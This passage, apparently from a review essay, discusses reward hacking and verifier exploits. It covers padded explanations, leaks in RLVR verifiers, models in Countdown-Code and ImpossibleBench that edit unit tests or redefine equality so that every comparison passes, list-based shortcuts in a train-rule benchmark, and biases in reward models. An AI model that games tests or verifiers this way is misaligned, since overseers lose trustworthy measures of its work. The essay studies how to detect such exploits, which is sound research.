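Suppose the team adds a fourth set of questions with a repaired verifier, so that R = C. A wrong answer with the phrase, which used to earn 1, now earns 0. C and E together no longer determine the reward in the same way across all the sets of questions. The other three sets of variables had already failed, so invariant causal prediction now rejects all four sets of variables.

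The team would learn from this that the reward mechanism differs between environments, but not which version is right. On the statistics alone, the repaired verifier looks like the exception. Both causal methods also assume that the mechanism behind Y does not change, so their guarantees don't cover this case.

The next table shows what happens if the team trains on all four sets and the agent is right 60 percent of the time on the new one.

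| Questions | Honest attempt | Phrase alone | Attempt plus phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Repaired verifier | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The phrase alone still earns more than honest answers. If a fraction f of the questions had a repaired verifier and honest answers still averaged 0.6, the phrase alone would earn 1 − f, so honest answers would earn more only once f exceeded 40 percent. The best strategy is to attempt the question and add the phrase. The fourth environment thus gives the agent a reason to answer correctly again, but no reason to drop the phrase, which doesn't affect the repaired verifier's score. Optimising for the worst environment instead of the average leads to the same strategy. To remove the benefit of the phrase, the team has to penalise it or repair the other verifiers too.

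Training a classifier on new photographs of cows on beaches weakens the link between grass and the label "cow", without any change to the existing labels. The icy T-Maze likewise broke a link that only the agent's habits had maintained. But the verifier's code itself links the phrase to the reward, so new questions do not affect that link.

### More variety with the same flaw

One objection is that three environments are too few. Real training can draw on thousands of tasks, and an exploit that works in three of them might fail in others.

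An exploit would fail if some of the training tasks changed the flawed mechanism. Otherwise, more variety only makes the exploit's advantage clearer. Box surfing in hide-and-seek, for example, appeared despite varied layouts because the physics never changed. In Peters and colleagues' terms, adding environments with the same verifier can only strengthen the case that the exploit causes the reward.

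Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested this on deliberately faulty verifiers, each paired with a stricter one. One faulty verifier for arithmetic accepted an answer if the first number anywhere in it was right. One for code accepted programs that printed the expected result instead of returning it. Ray generated test answers and counted those that the faulty verifier accepted and the strict one rejected. Ray then changed the surface form of the answers without changing the type of bug they exploited:

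| Task | Original answers | Reworded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 49.8% | 51.3% |
| Tool calls | 86.9% | 88.8% |
| Code | 55.7% | 53.3% |

Changing the verifier had a much larger effect. When Ray required a clearly marked final answer, the arithmetic verifier accepted 28 of 120 wrong answers, down from 100. Stricter number matching reduced that to zero. The tests used generated answers and simple search procedures, so they show that the flaw remains exploitable but don't establish that a trained language model would find it.

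In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The model had to cite the features of the request that mattered to the decision. Only 124,416 requests were possible, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered and score every explanation correctly. One of their flawed verifiers checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that cited every feature always passed.

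Training used 12 access-control programs, and testing used four others. On the new programs, the flawed verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 before training to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871. With the flawed verifier, the explanations grew to an average of 7.5 and 8.6 cited features in the two runs, and one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. This padding also carried over to 14 real public policies.

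This is direct evidence against premise 4, because the exploit kept earning a high score in environments the model had never seen. The damage to the true score also appeared in all ten replication runs, although it exceeded two standard errors in only seven and its size varied considerably.

### What a robust agent has to know

A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) helps explain such results. It applies to an agent that adapts to many different changes in its environment without retraining, and whose expected score after each change is within δ of the best possible score. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of the kind they study, anyone who knows how the agent would act after each change can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and at δ = 0 the model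 is exact.

One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To keep judging risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. Links between symptoms and risk memorised on the old ward would not be enough.

The theorem applies to whatever objective the agent is scored on, so robust success requires knowing what causes the scored outcome, whether that is the designer's intended outcome or R. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any objective defined on the same environment. An agent could therefore use the same knowledge to answer honestly or to exploit a verifier, and robust success does not show which it is doing.

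The theorem applies to exploits only with qualifications, because it covers changes to the environment but treats the objective as fixed and known. Repairing the verifier changes the objective, so the theorem doesn't cover it. One could instead treat the verifier's version as part of the environment. An agent that stayed close to optimal across versions would then have to know how the version affects which answers pass, and it could use the phrase wherever it still worked.

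The proofs also assume that the agent's decision does not change the environment on which its score depends. This holds when an agent answers a question for a fixed verifier, but not when it steers a boat round a loop. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to tasks like the second, which a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) addresses.

### Whether training amplifies verifier errors

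The example with the phrase assumes that the agent finds the trick and that training reinforces it. Researchers disagree about whether this happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains language models using verifiers. Some argue that a model inherits its errors from the base model, the model before RLVR, while others argue that RLVR amplifies them. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is a leak, and the hack fraction is the share of accepted answers that are leaks.

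The theoretical case for inheritance starts from a common form of training that penalises departures from the base model. With β as the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

Every accepted answer has R = 1, so training multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers to a question by the same factor. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time, a leak 10 percent of the time and rejected answers the other 60 percent. As β approaches zero, the rejected answers disappear, leaving 75 percent correct answers and 25 percent leaks. The leak becomes two and a half times as common, but its share of the accepted answers stays at a quarter.

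In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python problems. One version was rewarded on the original tests, about three per problem, and the other on an automatically generated set of about a hundred. The original, looser tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on problems outside the training set the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, within Zhang's preregistered margin of 1.5.

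The share of programs that were wrong but rewarded was at its long-run level in the first steps and did not grow over 400 steps. Untrained base models produced the same wrong outputs, and two other model families gave similar results. These observations about the mechanism are exploratory, unlike the comparison of scores, and all the models were small.

*Countdown-Code* provides evidence for amplification. In its experiments, models solve arithmetic puzzles but can also edit the program that checks their answers. When eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on example solutions, about 1.2 percent of which cheated. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of those six reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent. In smaller models, a larger share of cheating examples made cheating begin earlier,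 even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

Gupta and Joshi resolve much of the disagreement by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. In one study they cite, flipping the reward on 40 percent of the questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.85 to 72.02 percent. A model cannot learn to trigger a random error the way it can learn to use a phrase that always works. This distinction does not fully explain why Zhang's result differs from *Countdown-Code*, because the errors in both are systematic. Zhang's weak tests accept the same wrong program every time.

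### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, looked for the missing factor in an experiment small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. The 64 prompts are the multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and the possible answers are the 100 strings from "00" to "99". The policy is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with only 101,706 parameters. For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and one wrong string.

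The wrong string that the verifier accepts can be different for each prompt, the same for all 64, or shared by some of them. The false-positive rate is always one wrong string in 99, so counting errors would not distinguish these verifiers.

Li and colleagues first trained a base model on a mixture of correct answers, random strings and a few examples of the leaks. It gave the correct answer 44.1 percent of the time and had a hack fraction of 0.128. They then trained it on the verifier's reward for 400 steps, with ten random seeds for each setting. The average results were:

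| | Hack fraction | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.128 | 44.1% |
| Each leak accepted by one prompt | 0.025 | 97.4% |
| One leak accepted by all prompts | 0.160 | 84.0% |

The explanation is that all prompts update the same parameters. Training raises the probability of answers that earn more than the average reward at a prompt and lowers the probability of those that earn less. When the network gives a particular wrong string at a prompt that accepts it, the update makes the string more likely, and part of this effect carries over to other prompts. When it gives the string at a prompt that rejects it, the update makes the string less likely, there and elsewhere. For a leak h at prompt x, this part of the change is

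d/dt log π(h | x) ∝ Σ_{x′} κ(x, x′) · π(h | x′) · [R(x′, h) − V]

V is the pass rate, meaning the share of answers that the verifier accepts, which the formula takes to be the same at every prompt. κ(x, x′) measures how strongly an update on h at prompt x′ affects h at prompt x. The term in brackets is 1 − V where the verifier accepts h and −V where it rejects it. If κ and π(h | x′) are also equal across prompts, and a share u of the prompts accept h, the sum is proportional to

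u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

A leak becomes more likely while the share of prompts it works on exceeds the pass rate. For example, a leak that works on 75 percent of prompts becomes more likely when the pass rate is 50 percent and less likely once the pass rate reaches 90 percent. A leak avoids this decline only if it works on every prompt.

The formula covers only one of several influences, and Li and colleagues found others of about the same size. It indicates a direction but does not predict exactly where suppression turns into amplification.

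They gave each prompt its own copy of the same base network to check whether the shared parameters were responsible. The hack fraction then rose by only 0.0019 each time the number of prompts sharing a leak doubled, compared with 0.0210 when the prompts shared one network. Even when all 64 prompts accepted the same leak, the separate copies reduced the hack fraction by 0.090 and answered 95.9 percent of the problems correctly.

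### How far the result holds

The hack fractions behind the 0.160 average varied widely between seeds. Nine of the ten lay between 0.02 and 0.22, and the tenth was 0.56. The median is 0.11, and the mean without the highest seed would be 0.114, both below the base model's 0.128. The experiment clearly shows that training suppresses a leak less when more prompts share it, but in this setting the average effect on the universal leak was too uncertain to call an increase.

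Whether training amplifies or suppresses a leak depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Li and colleagues reported the smallest rate that brought the verifier's reward within 0.001 of the best. At three times that rate, the universal leak's hack fraction rose by 0.600 on average and increased in all ten seeds, while training still suppressed the rare leaks. At the two highest rates, even the rare leaks grew in every seed. Still, widely shared leaks did better than rare ones at every rate where training converged.

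Two other training methods gave a clearer increase. With GRPO, an algorithm widely used for language models, the hack fraction changed by −0.103 for the rare leaks and by +0.663 for the universal one. With plain gradient descent, the hack fraction reached 1.000 for the universal leak and the network no longer gave any correct answers.

Training on varied prompts suppresses rare leaks, which supports the spurious-correlation account. A string that one prompt accepts and 63 reject has an unstable relation to the reward, as grass does to the label in photographs from many places, and training removes most of the leak without anyone identifying it. Premise 4 is true of such leaks but false of a leak that every prompt accepts, because no prompt provides evidence against that leak.

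In a further experiment, Li and colleagues started from a base model that gave the same wrong string about equally often at every prompt, and varied only which prompts accepted it. Sharing parameters then suppressed the string even when half the prompts accepted it. In the main experiment, by contrast, the base model had mostly learned each leak at the prompts that accepted it, so it rarely produced the string at the other prompts, and training on those prompts had little opportunity to discourage it.

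This result is more favourable to variety than the phrase example, where repairing a quarter of the environments was not enough. One likely reason is that the network could learn all 64 products, so correct answers eventually earned nearly the full reward, while the agent in the phrase example could not improve beyond 60 percent. Each answer in the multiplication task is also a single string, so the network cannot combine a correct answer with a leak.

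Li and colleagues suggest that the same factor could explain the dispute about language models, because the leaks in Zhang's tests are specific to each problem, while editing the test file in *Countdown-Code* works on every problem. They have not tested this explanation on those models, and it doesn't fully fit Zhang's results. Rewarded errors stayed level in two model families where the multiplication experiment would suggest a decline. Li and colleagues also planted their own leaks, in a network far smaller than any practical language model.

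### Which errors to repair

If widely shared errors are the dangerous ones, a team should repair those first. Li and colleagues tested this with a base model that had learned one universal leak and a separate leak for each prompt. One patch removed the universal leak from the verifier, and the other removed all 64 separate leaks. Each patch eliminated 64 wrong combinations of prompt and answer.

At the standard learning rate, the network answered 98.7 percent of questions correctly after the first patch and 90.9 percent after the second, a gap of 8 points. At three times that rate, the gap was 38 points, with a 95 percent interval from 22 to 55. The verifier's reward stayed at 0.973 or above in every case, so anyone watching only the reward would have missed the difference. With separate parameters for each prompt, the gap was still 6 points, so sharing parameters across prompts probably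 accounts for about 32 of the 38.

Penalising departures from the base model was a poor substitute for a repair. When each prompt had its own leak, a strong penalty returned the hack fraction to its starting value and cut correct answers from 97.8 to 82.1 percent, because it also prevented the useful suppression.

A team that does not know where the flaw is can still vary the mechanism by using several verifiers with different weaknesses. A trick that works on one verifier then fails on the others, just as exploiting a rare leak fails on most prompts. Verifiers whose errors differ are hard to find. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, made so many of the same mistakes that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

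## What a changed environment can show

Repairing a verifier makes a trick worthless, but changing the environment and seeing which strategies stop earning reward is not enough to identify the exploits. In the toy boat race, for example, one policy races straight to the finish and another circles beside the target. The table shows what each would earn, without retraining, after three possible changes to the environment, assuming that neither policy uses colour.

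| Change | Racing to the finish | Circling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 |
| New colours and background | 10 | 50 |
| The target pays only once | 10 | 1 |
| The finish pays nothing | 0 | 50 |

If a strategy earns less reward after the environment changes, it depended on whatever changed. That alone doesn't make it an exploit, because every strategy that earns reward depends on something, and all of them would fail under a reward function that gave no reward. In the boat race, circling looks like the exploit if hitting the target earns reward only once, but racing looks like the exploit if finishing earns none. Nobody would look for exploits by removing the reward for finishing, but only because everybody already knows that the boat is supposed to race. Someone therefore has to decide, based on the intended outcome, which parts of the task a strategy may depend on.

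Real patches involve the same decision. In a common benchmark for simulated walking robots, a trial ends when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues report that Batra's team removed this rule to find as many ways of moving as possible. The simulated humanoid fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. Restoring the height limit would patch an exploit for someone who wants a walking robot, but it would hide a discovery from someone collecting ways of moving.

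### Renaming the trains

A test can work very well when it is built on an intention that is easy to write down. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and their cars, and the direction each train was travelling, and asked for a short logical rule that explained the directions. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. A model can instead answer that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound. A verifier that checks only whether the answer gives each listed train the right direction accepts both. Helff and colleagues call this kind of check extensional verification.

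Their method, isomorphic perturbation testing, checks the same answer again after renaming the objects. Let 𝒯 be the task and Φ a one-to-one renaming of its trains and cars. For example, Φ turns train0 into t1 and car0 into c1, but leaves "red" and all other properties alone. An answer H is a shortcut if

H is correct on 𝒯, but H is not correct on 𝒯^Φ

Here "correct" means that H covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. The rule about red cars is still correct because t1 still has a red car. The list fails because no train is called train0 any more. The test needs only the model's answer, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are hidden.

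The answer must stay fixed while the names change, because a model that saw the renamed trains and answered again could write a new list. Listing works under any names, and renaming breaks only the list the model has already written. Training on more trains with new names would therefore not discourage listing, as long as the verifier stayed the same.

Renaming partly preserves the advantage expected from the spurious-correlation account, that a team could find exploits without guessing them in advance. GPT-5-mini sometimes listed the eastbound trains openly. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a rule, saying a train was eastbound if it had one particular car, or another particular car, and so on through the list. Renaming catches both exploits. Helff and colleagues had to know that names should not matter, but not how a model would misuse them.

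### Who listed and who reasoned

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of complexity. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts from the models that they classed as trained without RLVR, which included several GPT-4 models and the Ministral family. The other models produced 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. For GPT-5-mini, the count rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. (The paper's detailed table gives totals that differ by one from the 40, the 458 and the 84.)

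GPT-5-mini cheated more at high effort, but not because it reasoned worse. On the 250 hardest tasks, it found a genuine rule 8 percent of the time at low effort and 44 percent at high effort, while its shortcuts rose from 0 to 59.

The comparison between models is weaker than the totals suggest. One small model, GPT-5-nano, produced 368 of the shortcuts, about three quarters. Shortcuts still rise with difficulty without it, from 4 in the easier half of the benchmark to 128 in the harder half in the detailed table. But two models that did undergo RLVR, the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3, produced none. The models also differ in much besides RLVR, and Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. A closer comparison is between OLMo-3 32B, which produced no shortcuts, and OLMo-3.1 32B, which went through more RLVR in the same setup and produced 13.

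A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. The extensional verifier rewarded one copy, and a verifier that renamed the objects rewarded the other. They scored both copies with both verifiers, on a scale up to 10. In the extensional run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero, so changing the reward for the same tasks prevented the exploit. The contrast is large, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one run of each type, on one type of puzzle.

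### What the renaming leaves alone

The test works because the relevant intention can be stated in one sentence: the answer should depend on the trains' properties, not their names. Helff and colleagues built this intention into Φ. If they had also swapped "red" and "blue", the intended rule would have failed along with the list. If the task had been to write a departure board for these two trains, the list would have been the right answer.

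The renaming test can miss an answer that only lists the eastbound trains. Such an answer could describe each train in full, by the colour, length and load of each of its cars, and join the descriptions with "or". Renaming the trains would not affect it because it contains no names. The instructions ask for a minimal rule, but the test checks only the directions of the renamed trains, not the length of the rule.

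Few tasks have an invariance this clear. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that outside mathematics and code, the verifier is usually a stand-in such as a rubric or a learned judge. It is hard to say which changes should leave the score of a good essay or a considerate reply unchanged.

### Tests that a correct program must fail

A different alteration reverses the meaning of the result. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the unit tests in programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. If the instructions imply that f(2) is 4, an altered test might require 5. The models were told that the instructions took priority and that they must not edit the tests. A correct program therefore fails, and any program that passes must have broken the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered tasks in a set based on real software projects, but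 only 2.9 percent in a set of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests anyway. Others wrote programs that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer it required, or redefined the equality operator so that every comparison returned true.

In this environment the honest strategy fails and cheating still works, the opposite of what premise 4 predicts. The results can still be interpreted because Zhong and colleagues had decided that the instructions outranked the tests. Cheating rates changed a great deal when the prompt made this priority less clear. On one set of short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92 percent under a loose prompt and 1 percent under a strict one that told the model to stop and report any faulty test. The loosest prompt asked for a function that followed the specification and also passed all the tests, which no honest program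 could do.

Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks, because honest programmers learn from tests too. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored the honest performance. Read-only access stopped models from editing the tests, but they could still write programs that recognised them. A developer who hid the tests and looked only at which scores fell would have mistaken honest use of the tests for cheating.

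### Easier games

A strategy can also fail because the altered task is harder. To avoid this problem, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games to make them easier, or at least no harder, for people. Each of 128 people practised one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes and then played an altered version for another 15. People kept up their scores in many of the altered games. All the types of agent tested did worse overall, although one, IMPALA, still averaged above the expert human level.

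Their leading example is *Pong*, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can tell the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The researchers altered the game's memory so that the opponent stood still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. This hardly matters to a player who watches the ball, but agents that relied on the opponent's paddle began to miss the ball.

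The experiment is good evidence about what the agents had learned to use. It doesn't show that they had found an exploit, because in the original game they returned the ball and won points, as their designers wanted. Using human players to judge what counts as the same task also makes them the standard for how to play it. By that standard, AlphaGo's move 37 would also have looked like a flaw in 2016.

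### What a simulator makes up

When a policy trained in a simulator has to control a physical robot, reality supplies part of the standard. The policy should not rely on anything that exists only in the simulator, whatever the task may be. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, turned this idea into a method for evolving robot controllers, in which a program tries out many controllers and breeds new ones from the best. Jakobi divides a simulation into a "base set" of interactions modelled on real ones, such as how the wheels respond to the motors, and "implementation aspects", which only fill the gaps. The method has three steps:

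1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the desired behaviour.
2. Change every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next, so widely that a controller that uses any of them cannot score reliably.
3. Change the base set slightly from trial to trial as well, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the model.

The environment has to change between trials, because a controller can come to rely on noise that is present in every trial. In earlier experiments, controllers evolved to use such noise and then failed on the real robot.

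In one of Jakobi's experiments, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on its left or right, and turn to that side at the junction. The simulation, about 300 lines of code, treated most of the maze's walls as parts of an endless corridor, because the robot's sensors reached only about eight centimetres and their readings would seldom differ. Controllers that scored reliably in this crude simulation performed the task robustly on the real robot.

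The method guards against controllers that rely on something fictional and against those that rely on something real but tolerate too little error. A failure on the real robot does not by itself show which of these happened. The designer's intention matters here too, because the base set has to suit the behaviour the designer wants. Any real feature left out of the base set is randomised along with the fictional ones, so a robot could not learn to steer by a real mark on the wall if the designer had left it out, even if steering by it would be sensible. Jakobi acknowledges that a minimal simulation prevents evolution from using things nobody thought of, as it can in the real world.

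### Fireballs that go out

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) describe an exploit that depends entirely on errors in a simulated game. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scene from the video game *Doom*, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, and trained a network to predict what happens next. A much smaller network then learned to play using these predictions instead of the real game. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting during whole episodes, or that put out fireballs as they formed. The predictions were wrong in situations unlike the recorded ones, and the smaller network had learned to reach such situations. No movement puts out a fireball in the real game, so the exploit fails there.

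As a remedy, Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. A player acting at random in the real game survives 210 on average.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
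| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Up to a temperature of 1.15, more randomness lowered the score in the model and raised it in the real game. At 1.30 the model became too hard to learn much from, and both scores fell. Only the real-game score (right-hand column), which measures the intended outcome, shows which temperature is best.

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never shoot, whatever the player does, so nearly any policy gets a perfect score. In the real game, a player that never had to learn anything scores low, and so does a player that learned a trick. The low real scores at the top of the table therefore do not show that those players had learned to put out fireballs.

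Robotics researchers now train policies in much larger learned models and face similar problems. *WoVR* (2026) illustrates a counterpart to *Doom*'s fireballs, a robot grasp that succeeds in the model and fails on the robot. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores predicted sequences for such errors to limit the errors' influence on training. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained policies that exploited errors in their learned models, ran these policies on the real robot, and retrained the models on the recordings. For a humanoid robot that had to lift a box by its handle, seven rounds of this supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data. The researchers did not have to guess the errors, because the recordings contained the correct outcome.

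However, *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that policies trained on false predictions often still worked on the real robot. According to the paper, errors do little harm unless they dominate the training updates that matter for real movements. A policy's success on the robot therefore doesn't show that its training was free of false predictions.

### An exploit made of real physics

Moving a policy to the real world cannot expose an exploit that already works there. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an evolutionary algorithm that wired up ten transistors and tested each circuit physically. The goal was a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The score rewarded a steady frequency close to the target, but also a strong output, even if it was only noise. Without the reward for strong output, evolution never got started, because random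 networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate.

Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the printed tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The radio waves and the aerial were both real, so no test environment could have been more realistic.

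Turning off the computers in the laboratory would presumably have removed the circuit's signal. But the genuine oscillators from this work were fragile too. In 10 of 20 runs, evolution produced a circuit that oscillated within 1 percent of the target frequency. Replacing the transistors in such a circuit with nominally identical ones could shift its frequency by as much as 30 percent. Simulated copies of the circuits did not oscillate, and some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

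A change in the laboratory can thus stop a genuine oscillator as well as a radio. Bird and Layzell told them apart with an oscilloscope, which displays the signal itself. Successful oscillators produced a steady wave of at least 100 millivolts, while the others produced 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly changing frequency. The oscilloscope measured the intended outcome without any change to the environment.

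Even the radio is an exploit only relative to that outcome. Bird and Layzell's paper is about how new senses evolve, so they present the radio as a success. They knew of only one earlier device that had developed a new sensor in a comparable way.

### Four combinations

If failing after a change were the mark of an exploit, every exploit would fail and every legitimate strategy would survive. All four combinations occur:

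| | Survives the change | Fails after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploit** | Explanations that cite every feature, on access-control programs new to the model (Arunkumar and colleagues) | Moves that put out fireballs, in the real game (Ha and Schmidhuber) |
| **Legitimate strategy** | Turning towards the remembered light, on the real robot (Jakobi) | Steady oscillation at 25 kilohertz, with the transistors replaced (Bird and Layzell) |

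Each of the four cells has more than one example. Box surfing in hide-and-seek also kept working when the layout changed. The agent in the Frozen T-Maze had reached the right goal every time, but it failed when there was ice on its path.

Each entry holds for one particular change. The padded explanations would fail under a verifier that penalised unnecessary features. The fireball trick would keep working in a fresh episode of the same learned model. Jakobi's robot would turn the wrong way if it were now meant to go to the side opposite the light but its controller stayed the same. A different test can change which column a case belongs in, but its row changes only if the intended behaviour does.

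### Evidence without a definition

A defender of these tests can accept all this and point out that doctors take temperatures although a fever is not what makes an illness an infection. In the same way, failure in a changed environment might be useful evidence of an exploit without being part of the definition. This is right, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

odds(exploit, given failure) = odds(exploit) × P(failure | exploit) / P(failure | legitimate)

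Suppose that one in five high-scoring strategies is an exploit, and that a change to the environment breaks 80 percent of the exploits. If the change also breaks 40 percent of the legitimate strategies, a strategy that fails has a 33 percent chance of being an exploit, up from 20 percent before the test. If it breaks only 2 percent of the legitimate strategies, that chance rises to 91 percent.

Renaming the trains is a better test than either. A correct rule about the trains' properties cannot fail when they are renamed, so the bottom probability is zero and a failure is conclusive. Replacing transistors is a worse test because it also disturbs good oscillators. A change is informative when legitimate strategies withstand it, so choosing one takes some knowledge of what a legitimate strategy may rely on. To estimate the two probabilities from data, a team would need strategies that people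 had already sorted into exploits and legitimate ones.

The defence therefore succeeds even for teams that have only some of this knowledge. Helff and colleagues could not have listed every acceptable rule for every set of trains, but they knew that names were irrelevant. Jakobi needed to know only which parts of the simulation were invented, not how a robot would solve the maze.

A team without such knowledge can still learn something when a strategy fails. The failure shows that the strategy depends on something they changed, so they know where to look when they examine the behaviour itself. They learn less when the strategy still works, because their changes may not have affected the mechanism behind an exploit.

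## Where the spurious-correlation account holds

The spurious-correlation account works better where a model relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer during training. This happens in reward models learned from human preferences, in agents that respond to irrelevant cues, and in agents that pursue the wrong goal even though their reward is correct. The account fails for exploits like the boat's loop because the reward code itself rewards them.

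### Reward models as classifiers

A reward model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Annotators choose the better answer in each pair, and the network r learns to score it higher. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. With y_w as the chosen answer and y_l as the rejected one, training minimises

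−E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

Training a reward model on preference pairs is ordinary supervised classification. The pairs and their labels exist before training, and the network's scores do not change them. Length is a property of the network's input, and anyone can count how often annotators chose the longer answer. If good answers merely tend to be longer, length predicts the label without making an answer better, and the correlation can break on other data. All four premises of the spurious-correlation account can therefore be true of a reward model.

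In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. On school mathematics problems, they paired a wrong answer with either a concise correct one, averaging 171 words, or a padded correct one, averaging 477. The oldest model was biased towards padded answers. Several newer ones were biased towards concise answers, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

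Other biases were more uniform. Adding a phrase of doubt to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. Fein and colleagues also took questions that each model could judge correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then sided with the user in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

### A causal repair, step by step

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a definition of what a repaired model should do. Let T be a prompt with its answer, Z a spurious factor such as length, and T(z) the version of T that would have existed if Z had been z. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

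r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

Changing the length alone would then never change the score. Nobody can test this directly, because it is very hard to produce a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that differs in nothing else. Wang and colleagues therefore use a consequence that they can measure. Under their assumptions about what causes what, the scores of an invariant model are statistically independent of Z. Their method enforces this independence:

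1. Choose the factor Z and sort the answers into M bins by its value, for example by length.
2. For each bin m, collect the distribution p_m of the scores that the model gives.
3. Measure the distance between every two bins by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest squared difference between their averages over a broad class of functions.
4. Add these distances to the usual loss, with a weight λ:

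−E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ] + λ Σ_{m,m′} MMD(p_m, p_m′)

5. Train the policy on the resulting reward model in the ordinary way.

Wang and colleagues say that independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, but it is not always necessary. Suppose 40 percent of short answers and 60 percent of long ones are good, because informative answers need more words. A judge that gives good answers 1 and bad ones 0 will average 0.4 on short answers and 0.6 on long ones. The method penalizes this difference, even though padding an answer would not change its score. A second, conditional version of the method compares the bins separately for chosen and rejected answers, which should reduce the problem because quality varies less within each group.

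Wang and colleagues tested both versions on an 8-billion-parameter model. In one test, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of 80 percent of the chosen answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones. In another, they filtered sets of reviews so that every positive review mentioned a concept, such as price, and measured how much the concept alone made the trained model more likely to judge a review positive. In a third, they measured how much age, race and gender swayed the model's decisions, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant.

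| Measure, after training the policy | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional repair | Conditional repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 sampled answers contained the planted phrase | 92.67% | 62.64% | 19.78% |
| Bias from mentioning price, Yelp reviews (0 is none) | 18.88 | 6.86 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy on Yelp reviews that mention price | 71.47% | 98.35% | 99.04% |
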